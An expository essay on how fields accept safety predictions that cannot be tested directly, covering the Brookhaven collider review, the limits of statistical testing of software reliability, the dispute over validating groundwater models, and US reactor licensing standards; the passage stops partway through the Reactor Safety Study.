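# Standards of evidence for safety predictions that cannot be directly tested

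## What it means to accept a prediction that cannot be tested

Some safety decisions depend on predictions that nobody can check before acting. A regulator who licenses a nuclear waste repository has to judge how much it will leak tens of thousands of years from now. Similar decisions come up for buildings in earthquake zones, nuclear warheads that governments no longer test by detonating them and, more recently, the release of the most capable AI models. People in each field have had to set an evidentiary standard, a rule for how strong the evidence for a claim must be before a decision-maker may act on it.

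### The Brookhaven collider

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory collides gold nuclei at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, shortly before the laboratory switched it on, readers of *Scientific American* wrote in to ask whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek answered that it could not, but mentioned another hypothetical product, the "strangelet", a lump of quark matter that in the worst case would convert all the ordinary matter it touched. He thought a disaster implausible, but the press took up the story. A drug company can try a new compound on a limited group of people first, but the laboratory had no such option, as Johnson (2016) observes in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, because the question was whether running the machine would destroy the Earth.

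Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, for a safety review. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, they argued mainly from theory. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable, small lumps of it to last, the collider to be able to make them, and the lumps to carry negative charge. Experts considered each condition unlikely. The panel added evidence from nature. Energetic iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times in five billion years without destroying it, compared with about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions planned for the collider. The panel saw no reason for delay, and the experiments went ahead.

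### Why a test may be unavailable

A trial at Brookhaven was ruled out because a failure would have been irreversible. Elsewhere the obstacle is time, since no one can watch a repository for 100,000 years before licensing it. Some events are too rare to wait for, and a building may never experience the earthquake it was designed to withstand. Other tests, such as exploding a warhead, are feasible but forbidden. The substitutes for a direct test depend on the obstacle. A weapons laboratory can still test components and consult records of old explosions, and an engineer can shake part of a building. Someone worried about an unrepeatable catastrophe has to look for a natural process that resembles it and argue that the two are similar enough to compare.

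### Six questions

An acceptance criterion is the full condition for approval. Anyone who writes one answers six questions, even if only by default. The Brookhaven answers show how much a criterion can leave open.

| Question | Answer at Brookhaven, 1999–2000 |
|---|---|
| Which claim? | The collisions will not produce a strangelet that consumes the Earth |
| Over what period? | Ten years of running at full intensity |
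| Against what number? | None; the revised review gives upper bounds on the risk and declines to choose an acceptable one |
| By what standard of proof? | Exclusion "beyond any reasonable level of concern", on the strength of physical theory |
| Who judges? | Four physicists whom the laboratory's director selected |
| With what follow-up? | No known attempt to renew the authorisation after the review changed |

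In the first version of its report, the panel derived several bounds from the Moon's survival, on more and less cautious assumptions, and described two of them as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The physicist Adrian Kent calculated that the weaker of the two allowed a chance of up to one in 10,000 of destroying the Earth. After he objected, the panel refined the calculation by a factor of ten and withdrew the reassuring description. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, says that the United States government had by then authorised the experiments, partly on the basis of the original text. He wanted acceptable bounds to be agreed in advance, and experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate.

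Earlier precedents were even weaker. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) describes how a Berkeley laboratory relied on a one-page report from 1979 when it upgraded an accelerator about which physicists had raised a similar fear. The director's office could later find no copy of the report. Before the first atomic bomb test, Arthur Compton reportedly set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. As Kent points out, the technical analysis of that danger contains no probability, so Compton had nothing to compare with his limit.

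### Two kinds of uncertainty

A drawing pin tossed onto a table lands either point up or on its side. Even someone who knew the exact chance of "point up" could not say how the next toss would land. This is aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world. Most people do not know the exact chance either, and this is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Observing a thousand tosses will remove much of the epistemic uncertainty but none of the aleatory uncertainty.

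Most of the difficulty with an untestable prediction is epistemic, meaning that it comes from limited knowledge rather than chance. No one had seen a strangelet, so the bounds on the risk depended on assumptions about how strangelets form and decay. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz set out assumptions under which the Moon's survival gives no limit, and used the observed rate of exploding stars instead. Jaffe and colleagues then reported assumptions under which that limit also disappears.

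NASA's figures for the Cassini probe, which carried plutonium past the Earth in August 1999, show how a precise number can hide the same problem. The agency put the chance of accidental re-entry below one in a million. Johnson reports that this total included a probability of 3 in a trillion for software errors and 7 in 10 billion for navigational design errors. Cassini passed safely, but weeks later NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because some of its software used English units instead of metric ones. That loss makes 3 in a trillion very hard to believe as an estimate of how often NASA's software goes wrong, though one loss on a different mission does not refute the Cassini estimate.

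### How far testing can go

Where tests are possible, it is tempting to think that enough of them will settle the matter. A short calculation shows how many "enough" is. Suppose a system goes through *n* trials, each independent of the others and each with the same failure probability *p*. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

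(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly equal to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, after *n* trials without failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability *p* is about 3/*n*. This means that if *p* were higher than the bound, fewer than one test programme in twenty would finish without a failure. It does not mean that *p* has a 95% chance of lying below the bound. That conclusion would also require an assumption about how likely different values of *p* were before the tests.

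A tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim of one failure in a thousand, and running that many is often feasible. A claim of one in a billion requires about 3 billion. If each trial lasts an hour, a single copy of the system would have to run for about 342,000 years without a failure, or 10,000 copies for about 34 years each with no failure in any of them.

Rules for civil airliners require fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain that this limit is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli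 considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. They calculated that the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear if one copy were tested, or 114 years if 10,000 copies were tested at once.

Repairing faults as they are found does not make the method work, because testing finds the frequent faults first and the rare ones remain. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from testing a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

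The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble real use, that the tester recognises a failure on seeing one, and that the trials are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if an assessor suspects correlation and insists on the most cautious reading, a very long clean record can eventually lower confidence, because a system slightly worse than required, with strongly correlated runs, would produce such a record. In a case worked through in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), however, the cautious figure is close to the one that independence would give.

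### What earlier evidence can add

Nobody approves an aircraft on test hours alone. Engineers also know who built it, by what methods, and how similar products have behaved. Bayesian statistics allows for this by starting from a prior belief and revising it as the results come in. Littlewood and Strigini first took an observer with almost no prior belief, who watches a program run for *t*₀ hours without failure. For that observer, the probability that it will survive a further *t* hours is

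*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

Setting *t* equal to *t*₀ gives a probability of one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand without failure. To have the same chance over a billion hours, it would first need a billion hours of failure-free testing.

They then asked what an observer must already believe to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program has an even chance of lasting a million. In one of the more favourable cases they tried, the observer had to start with a probability of 0.458 that it would last that long. The test raised that probability only to 0.5, so nearly all of the final confidence came from what the observer believed beforehand.

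The argument therefore depends on whether a strong prior can be justified, and the usual sources of one are weak. One is the record of a firm whose development method has produced an ultra-reliable product every time. After *n* successes in *n* attempts, an observer who began in ignorance should give the next attempt a probability of success of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so ten successes still leave one chance in twelve that the next product falls short. Another is a mathematical proof that a program is correct, but the proof covers a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

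Redundancy can make a system much more reliable if its parts fail independently, but testing cannot establish independence at the levels that matter. If three teams write separate versions of a program, each wrong once in a million executions, and the system follows the majority, independent errors would bring the system's failure rate down to about 3 in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. Shared failures at a rate of one in ten million hours would invalidate the calculation for many systems, and a century of testing would probably not reveal one.

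Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot quantify reliability at this level. Littlewood and Strigini largely agreed, but held that combining tests with a good development record does raise justified confidence, though not by the several orders of magnitude required. Readers later credited them with a fixed limit, often a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, disowned that limit. They wrote that one can only support a claim together with a degree of confidence in it, and that the attainable combinations differ from system to system. Cheap computing had made far longer simulated tests possible, so doubt shifted to the test equipment itself. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful. He argues that quantification works in at least one meaningful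 case, though he doubts that it will be practical in every case.

### True, or good enough to act on

A safety prediction can be true even when the evidence for it is inadequate. A flight-control program may fail less than once in a billion hours, but nobody can know this on the day it is certified. A leakage forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten, on the other hand, may be adequate if the legal limit is a thousand times higher than the forecast. Hydrologists' dispute over whether anyone can validate a groundwater model is partly about this difference between truth and adequacy.

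Kent suggests testing whether an upper bound is adequate by asking if we would go ahead knowing that the risk was exactly that large. Dar and colleagues had called their limit, about 2 × 10⁻⁸ over the collider's ten years, "safe and stringent". Multiplied by the six billion people then alive, it comes to 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubted that any government would have approved a collider certain to kill 120 people. The leader of the European panel thought the multiplication absurd. A better objection is that it ignores the benefits of the research. Kent partly concedes this, but replies that benefits might justify a risk without making it negligible. He also leaves open whether theory alone, or theory and bounds together, were reassuring enough. His argument therefore shows that the bounds alone were not enough to justify running the collider, though not that Brookhaven was wrong to proceed.

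Regulators have responded in different ways to safety claims they cannot verify. The avionics guidance that Littlewood and Strigini criticised in 1993 set no numerical requirement for software errors and called for good practice and documentation instead. British authorities certified the Airbus A320, which depends on its software to fly, although *Design for Validation* quotes their head of avionics conceding that they could not fully verify that software. British nuclear guidelines of the same period allowed designers to assume a failure probability no better than 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, whatever its makers believed, so a plant that needed more had to get it from separate safety equipment. This seems the sounder response because it limits the claim to what the evidence can support. A regulator can also relax the requirement openly, much as reactor regulators state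 numerical safety goals. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini described this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and said that technical evidence should not be stretched to disguise it.

### Terms

In many of these fields, the developer or operator is now asked for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Other terms differ from field to field, and the table gives each a single meaning.

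| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Risk target | A numerical limit on the probability of a stated harm, usually per year or per facility lifetime |
| Subsidiary goal | A limit on something easier to estimate, used in place of the harm that matters, such as reactor core damage in place of deaths |
| Compliance period | The length of time over which a regulator requires a safety limit to be met |
| Reasonable assurance | The standard of proof in United States reactor licensing, which has no definition as a probability |
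| Reasonable expectation | The standard of proof for long-term repository safety in United States rules, which state that absolute proof is impossible |
| Performance assessment | A probabilistic calculation of how a whole repository will behave, built from models of its parts |
| Performance confirmation | Tests and monitoring after a licence is granted, to check the assumptions behind it |
| Validation | Showing that a model represents the real system well enough for a stated use; some authors hold that the word promises more than anyone can show |
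| Post-audit | A comparison, years later, of a model's predictions with what happened |
| Quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) | The warhead laboratories' method of comparing the distance to failure with the uncertainty in that distance |
| Fragility | The probability that a structure fails, given a stated level of shaking |
| Independent review | Examination of the evidence by people who did not produce it and do not depend on the result |
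| Frontier model | A general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available |

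## Groundwater models and the dispute over whether they can be validated

Hydrologists use computer models to predict how water moves underground and what it carries. Governments rely on these predictions to allocate water, clean up polluted sites and choose places to bury nuclear waste, which would most likely reach people through groundwater. In 1992 two American hydrologists argued that nobody can validate such a model. The dispute that followed was partly about what "validate" means and partly about how much a good match with past measurements proves.

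### What a groundwater model computes

Modellers start with a conceptual model, which describes the rock layers, the system's boundaries, the places where water enters and leaves, and the processes that matter. They then turn this description into equations and solve them, usually by computer (Maven's Notebook, *The what, why and how of groundwater modeling*, 2021).

Most of the equations come from two rules. By conservation of mass, the water entering a block of ground minus the water leaving it equals the change in the water stored there. Darcy's law, an experimental finding, gives the flow between blocks:

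*q* = −*K* × (change in head ÷ distance)

Here *q* is the flow through each square metre, *K* is the hydraulic conductivity (how easily the ground lets water through) and head is the level to which water rises in a well. The computer applies both rules to every block and solves for the heads. It then uses the heads to calculate the flow, and the flow to calculate how fast a dissolved contaminant travels.

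Hydrologists can measure heads in wells, but they know conductivity only from scattered tests, mostly on volumes of rock much smaller than a block in the model. They therefore calibrate the model by adjusting the conductivity and other unknowns until the computed heads match the measured ones.

More than one set of values can produce the match. Take a strip of aquifer that runs a distance *L* from a hilltop to a river. Rain soaks in evenly at a rate *R*, no water crosses under the hilltop, and the transmissivity *T* (conductivity times thickness) is the same everywhere. Once levels have settled, all the rain that soaks in uphill of a point must flow past it, so at a distance *x* from the hilltop the water level slopes by *Rx*/*T*. Adding up the slope all the way to the river gives the height of the water under the hilltop, measured from the river:

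*h* = *RL*² / 2*T*

The water levels depend only on the ratio of *R* to *T*, so doubling both leaves every level unchanged. Two models of a strip 1,000 metres long illustrate this.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rain soaking in | 100 mm a year | 200 mm a year |
| Transmissivity | 5,000 m² a year | 10,000 m² a year |
| Water level under the hilltop, above the river | 10 m | 10 m |
| Flow into the river, per metre of bank | 100 m³ a year | 200 m³ a year |
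| Time for a contaminant to reach the river | Twice as long as in B | Half as long as in A |
| Fall in level at the hilltop if new wells there take 50 m³ a year per metre of width | 10 m | 5 m |

Measuring the flow into the river would show which of these models is right in this simple case. Drilling more observation wells would not, because the models agree at every well. Real aquifers have far more unknowns, and rival models may differ in their conceptual basis as well as their parameter values. Bredehoeft (2003), in *From Models to Performance Assessment*, warned that hydrologists can often calibrate a wrong conceptual model adequately. Extra parameters make it easier to match the observations. In the artificial test case of *Data error and highly parameterized groundwater models* (2008), models with more parameters than observations came close to the observations while seriously misrepresenting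 the system. *Revisiting "An Exercise in Groundwater Model Calibration and Prediction" after 30 years* (2019) describes a student exercise, published in 1988, on an aquifer with many known properties. The quality of a model's forecast was unrelated to how well the student had calibrated it.

### The argument against validation

In *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992) used the cases of the Dakota Aquifer, salt beds in New Mexico and the Coachella Valley in California to argue that calibration has no unique solution. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that tests can refute a theory but never prove it, they argued that hydrologists can test a model and reject it, but that trying to validate it is futile. In *Ground-water models*, Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993) also worried that the word "validated" suggests to the public that a model is correct,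 which few modellers would claim of their own work.

The United States Geological Survey, the federal earth-science agency, told its staff to adopt the pair's preferred terms, including "history matching" and "model evaluation". In *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993), the agency conceded that new terms would not change how much confidence a model deserved, but hoped they would remind everyone how much was appropriate.

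Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz gave the fullest philosophical version of the argument that groundwater models cannot be verified, in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994). They argued that to verify a statement is to establish that it is true, which is possible only in a closed system such as a mathematical proof. Suppose a colleague says she will stay home and work if it rains, but it rains and she is out. She may have been sincere and left because of a death in the family, which her statement did not allow for. A groundwater model is open in the same way, because its inputs are incomplete, its blocks average away the fine structure of the rock, and even the measurements depend on assumptions.

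Philosophers call these extra assumptions auxiliary hypotheses. When a forecast fails, the modeller may be unable to tell whether the main idea or one of the auxiliary hypotheses was wrong. A successful forecast is even harder to interpret, because several models may give the same output and two errors may cancel each other unnoticed.

Concluding that a model is true because its output matches the data is the logical fallacy of affirming the consequent. Suppose a colleague stays home whenever it rains. If she is at home today, it may still be sunny, because she may have stayed home to work. A match with past data is also weak evidence of how a model will perform under conditions that have not yet occurred, and an input error too small to show up in decades of records can grow large over a much longer forecast.

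Oreskes and colleagues drew a different conclusion for each of three words:

- **Verification** of a model of a natural system is impossible. Programmers may verify a piece of mathematics inside it. Checking a numerical solution against an exact one is useful, but they preferred to call it benchmarking.
- **Validation** means establishing legitimacy, as with a valid contract. The word might suit a generic computer code that is consistent and has no detectable flaws. Applied to a model's results at a particular site, it misleads.
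- **Confirmation** is possible but always partial. More numerous and more varied matches make it more probable that the model is sound, and no quantity of them proves it.

Oreskes and colleagues criticized two official definitions most sharply. The Department of Energy had defined validation as showing that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world", and the International Atomic Energy Agency had asked for a good representation of the actual processes in a real system. Oreskes and colleagues argued that nobody could show, even in theory, that a model met either definition. They thought the same was true of many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models.

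They also objected to a common procedure in which hydrologists calibrate a model on half the data and "verify" it on the other half. The model usually fits the second half poorly, so the modeller adjusts it again, which turns the supposed check into further calibration.

### Replies from hydrologists and regulators

The French hydrologists de Marsily, Combes and Goblet answered in 1992 that Popper's doctrine was irrelevant. As Andréassian (2023) recounts in *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models*, they argued that nobody seriously expects conservation of mass to fail and that the exceptions to Darcy's law rarely matter. The shape of the aquifer and its parameters remain uncertain, but hydrologists can test these by predicting data they did not use in calibration. Success raises confidence, which was all the three wanted. Konikow and Bredehoeft repeated that the word "validation"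 misleads the public, though they agreed that checking old forecasts was useful.

Others kept the word "validation" but narrowed its meaning. Andréassian quotes the ecologist Edward Rykiel, who defines a validated model as one that is acceptable for its intended use because it meets specified performance requirements. The hydrologists Refsgaard and Knudsen applied the term only to a model of one site whose errors stay within acceptable limits outside the calibration period. They accepted that nobody could validate a general modelling system. Caswell had pointed out in 1976 that a model can succeed as a predictor but fail as an explanation.

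Vít Klemeš, a former president of the International Association of Hydrological Sciences, proposed four increasingly difficult tests for models of river flow: predicting flow in a different period, in a neighbouring catchment, in a contrasting climate (for instance, predicting dry years after calibrating on wet ones), and in a neighbouring catchment with a contrasting climate. Years later he wrote to Andréassian that he had always expected modellers to avoid these tests because they knew their models would fail.

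Regulators needed some procedure for evaluating models, whether or not it was called validation. In *Ohio versus EPA*, a case about power-plant emission limits, a federal appeals court had found the government liable for not trying to determine whether its model was reliable. Davis and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, who worked on model validation for the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, asked only that a model be adequate for a given purpose, in this case compliance with federal rules. Oreskes and colleagues objected that this takes the adequacy of the rules for granted. They also noted that the Sandia group's first step was to develop a strategy for demonstrating compliance, which presupposes the result.

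The Environmental Protection Agency responded to the critics by setting out a validation procedure that combined peer review with statistical measures (EPA 1994). EPA's later *Training Module on the Evaluation of Best Modeling Practices* preferred the term "corroboration". The National Academies' *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007) used "evaluation" and framed the problem as whether a model's behaviour matches the real system well enough for the regulatory context.

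Meanwhile, nuclear agencies were running joint validation exercises. In INTRAVAL, which the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate started in 1987, teams from several countries applied their models to the same laboratory experiments, field tests and natural analogues, which are places where radioactive elements have been moving through rock for a very long time. These comparisons can expose a badly modelled process and show how differently competent teams interpret the same data. Oreskes and colleagues classed all three kinds of evidence as confirmation. Laboratory and field tests are far shorter than the period for which a repository must remain safe. An analogue may be old enough, but investigators have to infer how it began.

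Oreskes (1998), in *Evaluation (not validation) of quantitative models*, used lead poisoning as an example and sorted the uncertainties into four kinds. Theoretical uncertainty concerns processes that scientists do not fully understand, such as how the body handles lead. Empirical uncertainty concerns quantities that are hard to measure, such as how much lead a particular child swallows. Parametrical uncertainty comes from simplifying the inputs, and temporal uncertainty from assuming that the system will not change. She concluded that nobody can demonstrate, before using a model of a complex natural system, that its predictions are reliable. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy matched the observations of its day, so its users could justifiably have called it validated.

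### How forecasts turned out

Post-audits, which compare a model's forecast with what later happened, provide some evidence in the dispute. The best documented concerns central Arizona, where a hydrologist named Anderson calibrated a model on about 40 years of records and forecast how far water levels would fall between 1965 and 1974. Konikow (1986), in *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model*, compared the forecast with measurements from 77 wells. The predicted declines exceeded the real ones by an average of 73 feet (22 metres), with a standard deviation of 47 feet (14 metres). Anderson had assumed the wrong amount of pumping, which explains the average error but not its pattern, because the largest forecast errors did not occur where the pumping figures were least accurate. Konikow suspected other faults, including that the model treated a three-dimensional aquifer as two-dimensional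 and ignored sinking land. He called this kind of post-audit a valuable method of "verifying" a model, but rejected that word six years later.

A forecast can also be roughly right because its errors offset each other, as Oreskes and colleagues warned. In 1965 a model of the Blue River Basin in Nebraska predicted water-level declines for 1982 that were similar in size to the measured ones. USGS's *Sustainability of Ground-Water Resources* explains that farmers had pumped far more than the modellers expected. With the true pumping figures, the model would have predicted much larger declines than occurred, apparently because it had too little water in storage and too little coming from streams.

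In North Dakota, the conceptual model itself was at fault. According to *Model Post Audit for the Sundre Aquifer, North Dakota*, modellers had expected 98 to 99% of the water pumped from the Sundre aquifer to leak in from the aquifer above. The actual share was 33%, and another 35 to 53% came from sideways flow within the Sundre aquifer.

Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five post-audits in which no model predicted the future accurately. The sample is small and was not drawn at random from all the models in use. Part of the error in Arizona and Nebraska came from guesses about what farmers would do, which a repository forecast may not need. But repository forecasts can share another weakness of these models. The records used for calibration were often too short, or came from a period of light pumping, and so did not show processes that became important later.

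Bredehoeft (2005), in *The conceptualization model problem*, tried to estimate how often new data overturn the conceptual model, an event he called a surprise. From what he described as limited data, he put the rate at 20 to 30% of model analyses. The true rate could be higher, since nobody discovers a surprise without collecting new data, or lower, since hydrologists are more likely to write up the surprising cases. Bredehoeft did not think the problem made models useless, and he advised modellers to gather as much data as possible, by several methods, and stay ready to change the conceptual model. Voss was more pessimistic in *The future of hydrogeology*, a journal editorial of the same year. He wrote that once modellers have reformulated a failed model to fit the new data, they again have nothing left to check it against.

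### Water through Yucca Mountain

According to *Are Arid Regions Always that Appropriate for Waste Disposal?* (2020), planners had long seen deserts as wastelands where little or no water reached the water table. This was much of the appeal of Yucca Mountain, a dry ridge where the Department of Energy proposed to bury waste well above the water table. The safety standard for the site eventually covered a million years. In the 1980s, project scientists commonly estimated that less than a millimetre of water a year flowed through the repository level, and they expected most of it to move slowly through the pores of the rock. By the late 1990s, their estimates had risen to several millimetres a year.

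Part of the reason for the change was chlorine-36, a radioactive form of chlorine that is rare in nature. Nuclear tests in the Pacific in the 1950s put a lot of it into the atmosphere, so water with an unusually high share must have fallen as rain since then. In the mid-1990s a team from Los Alamos National Laboratory reported such water in samples from a tunnel some 300 metres underground, mostly near faults. If the team was right, some water had come down through cracks within about 50 years, when seepage through pores would have taken thousands. That would show that a fast route existed, but not how much water used it. The higher estimate of average flow was based largely on separate measurements of rain soaking into the ground.

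Other scientists then failed to reproduce the result. The Geological Survey drilled new samples from the same zones, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found no bomb-test chlorine in them. The groups disagreed about how to collect the rock and extract the chlorine, since harsh treatment also releases old chlorine that hides the signal. The Department of Energy paid for a third study, at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, which reported in 2006 on the "previously conflicting results". Harper (2022), in *Questioning the conceptual model*, ranks the Yucca Mountain controversy among the most contentious in the history of geoscience.

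The disputed samples bear on whether bomb-test chlorine got down that far. They don't establish the total flow of water through the mountain, so the failure to reproduce them was no reason to return to the old estimate. The episode also illustrates Bredehoeft's worry that a project can spend years refining the numbers for flow through pores before anyone has good evidence on whether the water runs through cracks.

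### Which claims survive

If "validated" means that a model correctly represents the real system, as both official definitions said, the critics are right that groundwater models cannot be validated. Non-uniqueness is enough to show this, since models A and B fit the same wells and cannot both be correct. The critics' purely logical argument is weaker than it looks because it applies to every scientific hypothesis. Oreskes and colleagues accept that no such hypothesis can be verified, yet engineers rely on them to build bridges. Groundwater models deserve more suspicion than bridge calculations because the data are thin, rival models fit them equally well, and the record of forecasts is poor.

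The defenders are right that a model can be validated in the narrower sense, which is that a model of one site met a stated accuracy requirement on data kept out of the calibration. Calling such a model validated reports a test result and commits no fallacy. Relying on the model afterwards still requires an inference, which is fairly safe when the forecast resembles the test, with the same aquifer, similar pumping, and a horizon of a few years.

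Neither meaning of validation settles the repository case. Rykiel's definition depends on the model's intended use, which here is to forecast leakage, and nobody can check that forecast in advance. De Marsily and his colleagues can fairly say that mass will still be conserved in 10,000 years, but the errors found in the post-audits concerned pumping, storage and the routes the water took. Nordstrom (2012), in *Models, validation, and applied geochemistry*, adds that if modellers have to validate a model repeatedly, they do not mean validation. This is too strict, since an aircraft's airworthiness also needs renewing, but it is a fair criticism of anyone who treats validation as permanent.

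A regulator can still ask whether the choice of model changes the decision. If every plausible model predicts leakage below the limit, it does not matter which of them is right. But it is hard to know whether the list of plausible models is complete. *Hydrogeological conceptual model building and testing* (Enemark, Peeters and colleagues, 2019) reviews 59 studies that considered more than one conceptual model, and reports that several specialists think a complete list is impossible in practice. Only 33 of the 59 studies stated the model's purpose in their introductions, which leaves it open what the models in the others had to be good enough for. Reviewers at the National Academies nonetheless asked for this kind of comparison at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico, where the alternatives included vertical fractures in a water-bearing layer and changes in climate.

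Modellers can also pick whichever concept gives the worst result. This makes the calculation manageable and guards against underestimating the harm. But Enemark and colleagues caution that the worst assumption depends on which harm is being assessed, and that the worst assumptions may be inconsistent with one another. For example, more water flowing through a repository may corrode the containers sooner, but it also dilutes whatever escapes.

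## Nuclear reactors: safety goals and reasonable assurance

Nobody can run a nuclear reactor long enough to measure how often its core would melt. United States regulators have dealt with this in two ways. A plant must meet a legal standard stated in words to get a licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has also adopted numerical safety goals, which it uses mainly to judge whether its own rules are strict enough.

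### Adequate protection and reasonable assurance

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets a reactor operate only if the regulator finds that it will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress left the definition of adequate protection to the regulator, at first the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and later the NRC. The AEC's rules set the standard of proof as "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk to the public.

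Engineers in the 1950s could not estimate the probability of an accident, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). Instead, they assumed that certain severe accidents would happen, calculated the consequences pessimistically and added several layers of protection (an approach called defence in depth), but they did not calculate how much risk remained.

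The NRC decides plant by plant whether there is adequate protection. It presumes that a plant that follows its regulations meets this standard, but it can require more when it learns of a new hazard. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. To order improvements beyond that level at an existing plant, the NRC has to show that they would make the plant substantially safer and that the gain justifies the cost.

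The NRC has not tied reasonable assurance to 95% or any other confidence level. One example is a dispute over the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey. In the 1980s, workers found corrosion in the steel shell around the reactor, where damp sand had touched it. When the operator applied to run the plant for another 20 years, citizens' groups argued that it planned to measure the shell's thickness too rarely. An NRC licensing board (2007) found "reasonable assurance", with no stated probability, that the shell would keep its safety margin given the planned measurements and the rest of the maintenance programme.

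The groups also tried to challenge the calculation of how thick the shell had to be. A new study by Sandia National Laboratories had used a much more cautious value for one factor than General Electric had used in 1991 (0.207 instead of 0.340). The board refused to hear the challenge because General Electric's value was not new information and the groups had raised the issue too late. The NRC commissioners let the board's decisions stand in *AmerGen Energy Company, LLC (License Renewal for Oyster Creek Nuclear Generating Station)* (2009). An undefined standard leaves room for engineering judgment, but outsiders can't easily tell what evidence would have fallen short.

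### Fermi 1

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build Fermi 1, a fast breeder reactor, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. Breeders, then a new type of reactor, make more fuel than they use. The AEC's panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), would not say whether the reactor would be safe. The AEC issued a provisional construction permit that August anyway, without a public hearing. Three labour unions objected that the AEC needed as firm a safety finding to allow construction as to allow operation, and an appeals court agreed.

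The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). The majority held that Congress had intended licensing to proceed in steps. The AEC could allow construction if it had reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could run safely at the site, and leave the definitive finding until the design was complete. The AEC had said that it would demand a higher degree of reasonable assurance before it allowed operation. "Reasonable assurance" therefore covered two levels of proof, neither defined numerically. The majority thought licensing in steps was sensible because reactor technology was changing fast and engineers might solve some problems during construction.

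Justice William Douglas dissented. Once a company had spent millions, he wrote, the momentum would be on its side, and "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" The majority replied that the AEC had no authority to consider the investment, that the company was building at its own risk, and that it would have to raise the reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing at each. This answers the legal question, but Douglas was worried about how officials behave under pressure, which a legal prohibition may not change.

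The AEC later licensed the plant. On 5 October 1966, while the reactor was running well below full power, a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of liquid sodium that cooled the core, and fuel in two assemblies partly melted. The zirconium had been added late in the design to make the reactor safer. The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed in 1972. The accident shows that years of hearings and expert review had missed a way for the fuel to melt, though it does not prove that the AEC's finding was wrong, since nobody outside the plant was harmed.

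### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority suggested limiting how often an accident could happen according to how much radioactive iodine it would release. But nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk of a light-water reactor, the most common type, until the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, in 1975.

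The method, now called probabilistic risk assessment, starts with a fault, such as a loss of power from the grid. Analysts estimate how often the fault occurs and multiply by the probability that each safety system then fails. Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 20 years. Both emergency generators fail in one such event in 1,000, and the operators then fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten. This sequence would damage the core with a frequency of

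0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year

Analysts add up the frequencies of all the accident sequences they can identify to get the core damage frequency. They then estimate how often radioactive material would escape and how many people would die.

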